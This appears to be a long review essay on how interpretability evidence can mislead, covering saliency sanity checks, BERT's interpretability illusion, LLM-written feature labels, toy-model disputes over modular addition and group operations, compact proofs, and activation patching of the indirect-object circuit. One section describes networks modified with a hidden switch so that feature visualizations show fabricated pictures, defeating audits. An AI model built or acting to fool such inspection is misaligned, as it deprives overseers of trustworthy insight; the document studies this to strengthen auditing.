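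The tuning plots in *Curve Detectors* had gaps at some orientations, which the team explained partly by "double curve" neurons that respond to two orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same network and found dictionary entries for curves at several of the missing orientations. One double-curve neuron split mainly into a left-curve entry, a right-curve entry and a leftover double-curve entry. The leftover entry shrank when Gorton penalised active entries more heavily. Gorton calls this a very early report and offers examples rather than a systematic survey. If the result holds up, the original neurons do detect curves, but they are not the complete family of curve detectors.

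Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on curve-detecting neurons but spent months. Some of the tests are even harder to apply to more abstract features. A curve is easy to draw and rotate by ten degrees, but Olah and colleagues suggest using a 3D model to do the same for a dog's head. For a property like sarcasm in text, it isn't clear what a researcher would vary smoothly, so synthetic examples and joint tuning become laborious or impossible. Olah and colleagues expected the arguments based on weights to remain easy to apply. That seems optimistic for handwritten circuits, since someone building a dog-head detector by hand would first need working detectors for eyes, snouts and fur.

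Researchers therefore tend to rely on the two arguments that take the least effort, feature visualization and dataset examples. Olah and colleagues considered the two together "already quite a strong argument" that their neuron detects dog heads. Whether they are right depends on how often each method misleads, and on whether both tend to mislead about the same neurons.

### Saliency maps and random weights

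The best-known warning about using pictures as evidence came from saliency maps. The simplest kind shows how much a slight change to each pixel would change the class score. Guided Backprop, a popular variant, produces a cleaner map by discarding negative values while working backwards through the network.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a trained image classifier, with random ones in 17 stages, working from the output to the input. After each stage, they made a new map for the same photograph. A map that explains the trained network should change a lot, because the randomised network can no longer classify anything.

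When Adebayo and colleagues randomised parts of a network, plain gradient maps changed, but Guided Backprop maps did not, however much of the network they randomised. With Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation. The correlation between the signed values in the old and new maps had fallen to about zero almost at once, but someone judging by eye would have missed the difference. The researchers also showed that an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no trained model, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

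In another test, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise the wrong answers, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training set. Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later found that, among the methods it tested on images, all those that leave the gradient calculation unmodified respond to randomised weights.

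Two replies showed that a saliency method can fail the test for reasons other than a flaw in the method. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a trained network and a random one may both give maps that highlight it. They built tasks where the right map was known and easy to distinguish. In one, each image paired two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop now passed. Its map highlighted only the relevant object for the trained network, but both objects for the random one.

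Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticised how the test is scored. It rewards low similarity between the maps made before and after randomisation, so a method that produces pure noise scores very well despite being uninformative. Randomising the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers ignore a patch of grass, a faithful map should leave the grass unmarked both before and after, but the test penalises that similarity. When Binder and colleagues instead covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the classifier's output, Guided Backprop did substantially better than plain gradients, which reverses the earlier ranking.

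The two replies make the test less decisive, since a sound method can fail on a badly chosen task and noise can pass, but neither disputes that an explanation of a network should depend on that network. Methods designed to pass the test also appeared quickly. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified existing maps by making the possible labels compete for pixels.

Researchers now often run the randomisation test on their own methods. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses it to evaluate a new image classifier and reports low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extends the idea to other tools, including sparse autoencoders, which also find apparently interpretable features in random networks.

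### One neuron, three stories

Real examples can mislead too. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. Among 164,246 sentences from the question site Quora, the top ones asked about the meaning of songs. But in a set of Wikipedia passages, the top ones began with dates and described historical events, and in a sample from novels, they described people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies.

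To find out how common this was, the researchers collected top-ten lists for 25 randomly chosen neurons and 33 random directions in the activations, and added 29 lists of random sentences for comparison. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each list without knowing whether its sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons and 14% of the lists of random sentences, so the patterns weren't simply imagined. But both also found a pattern in 82% of the lists for random directions. Across four datasets, the lists for each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns.

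The result for random directions is more damaging than the finding that a neuron shows different patterns on different datasets, which might only mean that neurons are polysemantic. If arbitrary directions give equally convincing lists of examples, a convincing list for a neuron is no evidence that the neuron has a special role in the network.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to be close together and have something in common. Annotators also added some error, as one found 23 patterns in 40 directions and another found 40 patterns in 25 directions.

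Some directions kept their meaning across datasets. The researchers checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs in any single dataset, but only 1.9% in all four. They advised testing interpretations on several datasets.

Later studies have tried to avoid the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) took its examples from the Pile, a collection of many smaller text datasets, and confirmed that the top examples for its neurons came from at least two of them, but it studied the neurons only at their highest activations. Gorton divided each image feature's activation range into ten equal intervals and sampled photographs from every one, but used a single dataset. A researcher needs both precautions, sampling the full range to see what a feature does when it fires weakly and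 using varied data to see what it does on text that a single dataset lacks.

### Networks built to deceive

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether someone could make feature visualizations show whatever they wanted. As an image goes from noise to a finished visualization, it never looks much like a photograph, so they added a small classifier to InceptionV1 that told such images from photographs with 99.49% accuracy, and used it as a switch. On photographs, a modified neuron responded to feathers as before. During feature visualization, the switch connected it to a different neuron, so the picture showed a doughnut.

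By repeating this for every neuron in the last layer, they could shuffle all the pictures or replace them with the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second technique needed no classifier. They gave ResNet-50, another image network, extra units that stay inactive on photographs and become active only at the extreme activations that visualisation produces. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical pictures, with no change in accuracy.

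Nobody expects ordinary training to produce such a switch, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. They made a visualisation for each class, ran it through the network, and compared its activations in each layer with those from photographs. Through the first two-thirds of the layers, activations from the "cat" visualisation were about as similar to those from cat photographs as activations from photographs of unrelated classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third. They conclude that feature visualisations don't explain how the network processes natural images.

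That conclusion is a little broader than the experiment supports, since it covered only visualisations of last-layer neurons in one network. Curve detectors are in much earlier layers, and the evidence for them also includes drawn curves and photographs. But the dog-head neuron has less evidence of that kind, and it is closer to the features people most want to understand.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what anyone can infer from the most and least exciting inputs. Knowing those two inputs and their activations, f_max and f_min, a person can always guess the midpoint for any new image and be wrong by at most

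(f_max − f_min) / 2

For neural networks in general, no way of reading the pictures guarantees a smaller error, because there is always another network with the same two extremes and very different behaviour between them. This is a worst-case result, and a picture can be informative without meeting such a strict standard. Even a plain weighted sum of several inputs fails it, although the optimised input for that sum correctly shows which inputs raise the output and which lower it.

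They recommended using feature visualization to explore rather than to confirm, and combining it with other methods. They also warned against relying on it to audit a model that someone else trained, since the developer could have tampered with the pictures. Adding dataset examples doesn't fully remove that risk, because a developer can manipulate those too.

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) tried to repair the method by optimising an image to match the distribution of real reference images' activations in several layers, rather than to maximise one neuron's activation. This discourages repetitive patterns, and the pictures were easier to understand in evaluations that included a user study. For a neuron inside the network, however, the reference images are the patches that activate it most, so the picture inherits some accidents of the dataset, such as the grass behind most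 photographs of animals. Görgün and colleagues counter this by giving more weight to activations that contribute to the chosen neuron. Even so, their pictures are no longer evidence independent of the dataset examples.

The 2017 technique is still in use. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applies it to directions that are supposed to represent concepts such as "boat" or "horse", and compares how much background scenery appears in the pictures. It treats the pictures as suggesting "a degree of alignment" with the concept and also relies on other measurements, which is roughly the role Geirhos and colleagues recommended for such pictures.

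### Labels written by language models

Sparse autoencoders can produce millions of features, far more than people can inspect, so researchers now have language models write the labels. In an influential version of this procedure, published by OpenAI researchers in 2023, GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. A model then used only that description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of new passages. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Another method, which takes less compute, gives a model the label and a mixture of passages and asks which ones should activate the feature.

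*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) objects that using a language model to label neurons makes the explanation depend on a second black box. Scoring each label by how well it predicts the neuron's activations partly answers this objection, because a label that predicts them is useful wherever it came from. The strength of that evidence depends on which passages are in the test.

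In an invented example, 5,000 of a million passages mention song titles, and a feature fires strongly on 1,000 of those and weakly on 20,000 passages that contain dates. A language model labels the feature "song titles" based on the strongest examples. The label is then tested on 50 of the strongest passages and 50 random ones. It is right about all 50 strong passages. The random ones will include about one date passage, where the label wrongly predicts that the feature is silent, and probably no song-title passage on which the feature is silent, so the label scores about 99%. But it describes fewer than 5% of the passages on which the feature fires, and the feature is silent on 80% of the passages that fit the label.

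Correlation scores have a similar weakness, since a few large activations can outweigh many small ones. A better test would deliberately sample weak activations and also include passages that fit the label but weren't chosen for their activation. The same gap kept Cammarata and colleagues from giving a precision–recall curve for their curve neuron, although they had looked at hundreds of images by hand and knew about the gap.

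Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran a stricter test in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They checked OpenAI's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL by testing whether each neuron fired on all the text that fitted its label and on no other text. Even the highest-confidence labels had high error rates. Intervening on the neurons also had little or no effect on how the model handled the concepts named in the labels.

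In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) found that labels written from the inputs that activate a feature often fail to describe how the feature affects the model's output. They proposed also using the words that become more likely when the feature is active. A label based only on inputs may accurately describe what activates a feature but still be a poor guide to how turning it up would change the model's behaviour.

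## What does solving a toy model establish?

A label or picture for part of a large language model can always fail on an input that nobody tried. A small network trained on a mathematically defined task avoids this problem because researchers can run it on every possible input and study all of its weights. Solving such a "toy model" therefore became the closest thing the field has to a standard of proof, but researchers have had to revise several of the best-known solutions.

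### Adding numbers on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again from 0, like hours on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. It soon memorised those pairs but got the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

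Nanda and colleagues claimed that the trained network places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles. Let p be 113 and let k be a whole number, called the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. The number a then sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The embedding, which is the table of starting values for each input, supplies the cosine and sine of wa and wb. The attention heads and neurons combine these using two identities from school trigonometry:

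cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For each possible answer c, the output weights then turn the combined angle back by wc:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

The network does this at several frequencies, and the score for c is a weighted sum of the resulting cosines. A cosine is never more than 1, and all of them equal 1 when c is the right answer, so the right answer scores highest.

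A single frequency would in principle be enough to identify the right answer, but the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they all counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, because a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency usually scores low at another.

Nanda and colleagues gave four kinds of evidence. They measured damage by the network's loss, a measure of prediction error.

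| Evidence | What they found |
|---|---|
| Periodic structure | The embedding contains only six frequencies of any size, and later parts of the network use five of them |
| Output weights | Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce the map from neurons to scores almost exactly, and the neurons' activations along them closely match the cosine or sine of w(a+b) |
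| Individual neurons | For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with one frequency explains over 85% of the variation in activation |
| Ablation | Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raises the loss a lot, while removing everything else lowers it by 70% |

They also used the explanation to find gradual progress during training that the accuracy curve did not show. At each stage they measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and without them. The circular algorithm formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped afterwards, when the network lost its memorised answers.

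Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse engineered the algorithm, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) objects that they treated the neurons as a black box. They had shown that the neurons' outputs contain the right trigonometric functions, but not how the neurons compute them. Each neuron adds up its inputs and replaces a negative total with zero, an operation known as ReLU, and it isn't obvious how this could multiply a cosine by a sine. The paper proposes that the neurons together approximate an integral, much as one can estimate the area under a curve by adding up thin strips.

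### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on the same task with 59 numbers. The behaviour of a standard transformer fitted the algorithm above, which they called the clock. In another network, they fixed the attention so that it always drew equally on both inputs. This network also learned the task and placed the numbers on circles, but used a different algorithm.

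The second algorithm averages the positions of the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the midpoint of 6 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. Both pairs add up to 4 on a clock, and every other pair that adds up to 4 also has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8. The network only has to compute which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in. The method fails for numbers directly across from each other, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle.

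At a single frequency, the two algorithms give these scores:

clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor shrinks to zero as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. With one circle the pizza network got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

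Zhong and colleagues identified the pizza network by testing where the two formulas differ. The correct answer's score depended strongly on a−b, as the pizza formula predicts. Small changes to the first input affected the scores in almost the same way as small changes to the second (a similarity of 99%, compared with 33% in the clock network). When they kept one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula 75%.

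A researcher who knew only about the clock could easily have mistaken the 75% figure for a decent fit with some noise. Much of the evidence in the table would probably have looked similar for a pizza network, which also has circular embeddings and a few important frequencies, and should also fail without them.

These results limit how far Nanda and colleagues' account generalises, though they don't overturn it for the network it describes. Networks with more attention tended to learn the clock algorithm, and wider networks tended to learn the pizza algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained met their strict definition of a circular embedding, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these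 networks for future work.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are versions of one more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from several pieces of partial information about it. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) adds some evidence from a very different kind of network, reporting that an image-generating model trained on modular addition uses the same trigonometric identities to combine periodic features. An abstract description can be true of all these networks, but it gives less detail about how any one of them works. A researcher who wants to predict which sums will be hardest for a network still needs to know whether it uses the clock or the pizza.

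### Two explanations of the same networks

In the dispute over group operations, two teams studied networks with the same architecture, trained on the same task, and disagreed about what the networks had learned. In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that can be combined, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must identify the single rearrangement equivalent to doing both in order. Modular addition is a simpler example of a group.

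Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices, which are square grids of numbers. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to every rearrangement so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. Such an assignment is called a representation. If ρ(a) is the matrix for a, the proposed score for a candidate answer c is

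trace of ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)

where c⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The trace is largest when c is correct.

Chughtai and colleagues' evidence looked strong. Two representations accounted for nearly all of the embeddings and for 84.8% of the variation in the scores. They recovered the matrices for the combined rearrangement from the neurons, almost without error. Removing the main product component raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, compared with about 4.8 for random guessing. Removing the parts they regarded as noise did not hurt performance. However, the product accounted for only 11.3% of the variation in the main set of neurons, and most of the rest reflected the two inputs separately.

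Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and noticed that most neurons took only a few distinct values. A neuron might respond the same way to all rearrangements that put the same object in a certain place. These classes of rearrangements are called cosets. Each neuron adds a value for the first rearrangement to a value for the second, and the two cancel out when the combined rearrangement puts a particular object in a particular place, so if the neuron fires, that placement is ruled out. Combining this information for five objects and five places is enough to identify the answer.

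Stander and colleagues had good evidence too. In 126 of 128 networks, removing the neurons that didn't fit the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged. They then intervened on the networks to test specific predictions. Swapping the embeddings for the two inputs reduced accuracy to 1%. Reversing the sign of one embedding reduced it to 0%, but reversing both left it at 100%, as expected if the values only need to cancel. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, which they thought the matrix account did not predict.

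Stander and colleagues also argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication was consistent with cosets. For example, the network's scores track the trace, but the number of cosets that the right answer shares with c tracks the trace too. They found no sign that the neurons multiply matrices, except for the simplest representation.

Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues had each tested networks for the properties their own account predicted, and found them. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found both sets of properties in every network they examined. But these properties described individual neurons, and neither account fully explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how ReLU multiplies matrices. Stander and colleagues had explained when a neuron's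 two values cancel, but not what the values should be when they don't, and had left out a constant that the network adds to each score.

Wu and colleagues filled the gap with a structure that both teams had missed. In the most common case, the network learns five evenly spaced points in a four-dimensional space. The matrix for each rearrangement of the five objects rearranges these points in the same way. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of points, and the neurons for all 25 pairs together produce a score that is highest for the right answer. A neuron's response to one input has this form exactly when it fits both earlier descriptions.

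The new account also explains why networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn representations with smaller matrices more often, but these two have matrices of the same size. Wu and colleagues calculated that a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the more common representation and at least 100 for the other.

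They then repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no cosets of the required kind, so these networks could not be using the coset algorithm. The interventions still had the same effects. Swapping the embeddings reduced accuracy from almost 100% to 4%, reversing one sign reduced it to 0%, reversing both did no damage, and using the absolute value lowered the loss. The original results were therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, although different results would have counted heavily against it.

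*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* uses this dispute to argue that peer review is not enough, since both conflicting papers had passed it. Stander and colleagues drew a similar lesson from their own work, writing that it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident in a conclusion even in such a simple setting.

### Explanations as proofs

Wu and colleagues also tested the explanations by turning them into mathematical guarantees, a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof, a higher guaranteed accuracy, or both.

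Gross and colleagues trained networks with a single attention head and no neurons to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies whatever it attends to. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs. Three of their 102 proof strategies show the trade-off:

| Proof strategy | Approximate operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
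|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Split the network into three paths and check each one | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Rely more heavily on the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The middle strategy needs about four million times fewer operations than trying every input, and loses less than five percentage points. The shortest of the three needs 16 times fewer still but loses 25 points, because the explanation is not quite accurate. The proof must assume the worst about any part of the network it doesn't explain. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that always picks the most damaging value.

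For the group networks, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that builds an idealised network following the explanation exactly. For each input, the program calculates the right answer's lead over the other answers in the idealised network, and how much the real network's scores could differ. If the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must also be right. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs for which this holds. A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the program checks the explanation against the real weights.

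Wu and colleagues tested both accounts on 100 networks trained to combine rearrangements of five objects. The coset account gave a guaranteed minimum accuracy of 0% for every network, while their own account gave an average of 50.4%. Computing the guarantee from their account took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. The guarantee was near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. Many of the networks where it failed lacked the structure that the account describes. Without these networks, the average guarantee was 91.7%, but the researchers decided what to exclude by inspecting failures, so 50.4% is the fairer measure of how widely the account applies.

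The networks that failed still had the properties both earlier teams reported, so the proofs revealed gaps that weaker tests had missed. A low guarantee is weaker evidence against an explanation than a high one is for it. Wu and colleagues note that their coset proof may have given a lower guarantee than necessary, because translating an informal explanation into a formal one takes judgement. The proof establishes the network's accuracy, and we can only infer that the explanation describes the real mechanism from how much it helped the proof.

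*Evaluating Explanations* recommends compact proofs for judging any causal explanation, however researchers found it. These proofs are hard to apply to larger networks. Gross and colleagues found that small unexplained errors compound from one part of a network to the next. The errors may partly cancel out in practice, but unless someone can show that they do, the proof has to assume the worst combination, and it soon guarantees nothing. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main bottleneck for larger models is writing the proof, which researchers have so far done by hand.

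A proof also needs an exact statement of what the network should do. "Name the largest of four numbers" is such a statement, but nobody has written one for "answer honestly".

### Systems with a known answer

Researchers can test their methods on a system people already understand, instead of trying to prove an explanation of a network. Daniel Tan's claim that lesions fail to explain a microprocessor is based on a well-known experiment, which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording published in 2017 as *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with 3,510 transistors, and studied it with standard neuroscience methods. The "behaviours" they tried to explain were three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

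Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and found that some were necessary for one game but not for the other two. These transistors perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that the one game happens to need, so it would be a mistake to call one of them a Donkey Kong transistor. The activity of some transistors also varied with the brightness of the pixel the chip had just displayed, although they don't process brightness. The methods found many patterns but not the organisation that an engineer would describe.

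The comparison with neural networks is imperfect. A microprocessor is a general-purpose machine, and much of what makes Donkey Kong different from Pitfall is in the program, which disabling transistors can't reveal. A trained network stores what it has learned in its weights. Jonas and Kording also applied their methods without a specific hypothesis. Someone who already suspected that a set of transistors added numbers could have designed a much better test. Still, the experiment shows that a part can be necessary for exactly one behaviour without being specialised for it, and the same could be true of an attention head.

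Other researchers build networks whose workings they already know. Tracr, which David Lindner, János Kramár and colleagues released in 2023, translates a short human-written program into transformer weights. The program might sort a list or count how often a symbol appears. Because the researcher knows what every part does, any method that gives a different answer is wrong. But a compiled network is much tidier than a trained one. It normally keeps each variable separate, so a method can succeed on it without being able to handle superposition.

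Rohan Gupta, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues introduced InterpBench in 2024 to make the test more realistic by training the networks. During training, they use activation patching and penalise the network if its output differs from what the planned algorithm would give, or if parts outside the planned circuit affect the output. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary network, and researchers can rank methods on a leaderboard by how much of the circuit they recover. But because patching defines the right circuit, the test may favour discovery methods that also rely on patching.

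Planted circuits can show that a method fails and how often. The modular addition networks couldn't do this until someone had explained them. But people choose which algorithms to plant, and they choose ones they can write down, so a method could do well on every planted circuit and still miss computations that training produces but nobody would think to write.

### From small networks to large ones

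Chughtai and colleagues argue that if different networks learn the same features and circuits, researchers can study toy models and apply what they find to large ones. If not, researchers should put more effort into automated methods that work directly on the models people use. Chughtai and colleagues believed that all their own networks used the same general algorithm, but networks that differed only in their random starting weights learned different representations, and different numbers of them. Later disputes weaken even the claim about the general algorithm, since Wu and colleagues could explain only about half of their networks.

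Toy models may also make interpretability look easier than it is. Researchers choose tasks with a well-understood mathematical structure, so they know which patterns to look for. Stander and colleagues write that earlier projects succeeded largely because a clear circuit reflecting the true structure of the task had emerged. They say they had the advantages of access to every input, a small network, and mathematical tools made for exactly this problem. They also chose networks that had finished grokking, which tend to have cleaner circuits. Nanda and colleagues point out that analyzing their network took a lot of manual work even though it solved one simple task with one circuit, and that larger models use many circuits for much harder tasks.

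A successful explanation of a toy model shows that training can produce an algorithm people can understand, but not how often this happens. It also provides little evidence about whether the same methods would work on a language model.

Failures on toy models carry over to larger models better than successes do. If an intervention gives the same result in a network that can't contain the claimed mechanism, researchers have no reason to trust it more in a model where they can't check. Still, a method can fail on a toy task for reasons specific to that task, as Yona and Greenfeld showed for saliency maps and handwritten digits. But the failures in this case were mostly errors of inference that don't depend on the network being small. A formula explained 75% of the variation in a network that used a different algorithm, and a set of interventions seemed to confirm an algorithm in networks that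 could not run it.

Mistaken explanations are harder to detect in larger models. Zhong and colleagues could rule out the clock algorithm because they had an exact formula for the alternative and could compare both with every score the network produced. For a large language model, researchers usually have one explanation, a sample of inputs and no formulas for alternative explanations, even though several may fit equally well.

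## What does an ablation or patching experiment prove?

Researchers mostly test an explanation of a large language model by changing something inside the model and watching the output. According to *Mechanistic Validity*, a framework for evaluating claims about circuits, such claims typically rest on activation patching plus one form of ablation. The results of both depend on what researchers substitute for the original activation and on how the rest of the model reacts.

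### Removing and restoring activations

Zero ablation replaces an attention head's output with zeros and runs the later layers on the result. This can disrupt later layers that rely on the head's average output, even when that average carries no information about the prompt. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a reference set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on another prompt. Both keep whatever the prompts have in common. If a name should come next in all of them, the replacement output can still indicate that a name comes next.

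Activation patching needs two prompts and three runs. Suppose the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt and records the output. Finally, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt again, but overwrites one part's activation with the saved one. The usual score is the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome", and the result is

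recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the score is 3.0 in the clean run, −3.0 in the corrupted run and 0.6 in the patched run, the recovery is (0.6 + 3.0) / (3.0 + 3.0) = 0.6, which means the patch closed 60% of the gap. The recoveries for different parts don't have to add up to 1, so this doesn't mean that the part is responsible for 60% of the answer.

Researchers can also patch in reverse, inserting a corrupted activation into the clean run and measuring how much the score falls. The two directions can give opposite results. Suppose either of two heads can supply "Paris" on its own. Restoring one of them in the corrupted run recovers the answer, but corrupting one in the clean run doesn't change it. If the model instead needs both heads, restoring one doesn't recover the answer, but corrupting one is enough to lose it.

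Researchers use four terms for what such experiments might show:

| Term | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Necessity | The behaviour fails without the part |
| Sufficiency | The behaviour survives when only the part, or the circuit, keeps its normal activations |
| Completeness | The circuit includes everything the model uses for the behaviour |
| Minimality | The circuit includes nothing that the behaviour doesn't need |

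In the example where either head can supply "Paris", each head is sufficient and neither is necessary. A circuit with only one of them would reproduce the behaviour but would be incomplete.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. On 100,000 prompts made from 15 templates, the model scored the right name above the other 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Researchers still use the task as a reference point, but they report different success rates. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model.

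Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names, rules out the one that appears twice, and outputs the one that is left. They used path patching, which changes what a head sends along chosen routes and leaves its other effects alone. They took the replacement activations from sentences with three different names, where no name is the obvious answer. They first looked for heads that affect the output directly, then for heads that influence those. In total they identified 26 heads, which they grouped into seven classes.

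| Class of heads | Proposed job |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", signal that the name has appeared before, and where |
| Induction heads | Send the same signal, using what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads | At the last token, turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
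| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name when the name movers are missing |

Some of the evidence concerns what the heads do, not only whether they matter. Wang and colleagues suspected that the duplicate token and induction heads mainly pass on the position of the first "John". When they patched in outputs from sentences with a different position signal, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When they used sentences with a different repeated name in the same positions, it fell less than 8% as much. If these heads mainly passed on the name itself, changing the name should have had the larger effect.

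To test sufficiency, they mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, again taking the averages from sentences with three different names. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. But they left all the neuron blocks in place, and the model could not do the task when they removed all of those blocks except the first. The 87% therefore measures the combined performance of the 26 heads and neurons that the explanation doesn't cover.

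A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model, missing its logit difference by 0.1 compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit. The faithfulness score therefore gave no reason to include the extra heads. To check completeness, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and compared what was left. If M is the model, C the circuit, K the removed heads and F the average logit difference, then

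|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every choice of K. It was small when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst choice of K, they found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's normal logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete, and they reported that it failed their hardest tests.

Wang and colleagues also used the explanation to predict mistakes. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" too should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model rate the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, while an extra sentence about John did so only 0.4% of the time. This is good evidence for the general algorithm because these prompts were unlike the ones used to find the circuit. It is weaker evidence for the individual heads because, as Wang and colleagues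 concede, someone could have thought of the prompts without knowing the circuit, and the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which their analysis didn't cover.

### One circuit, many scores

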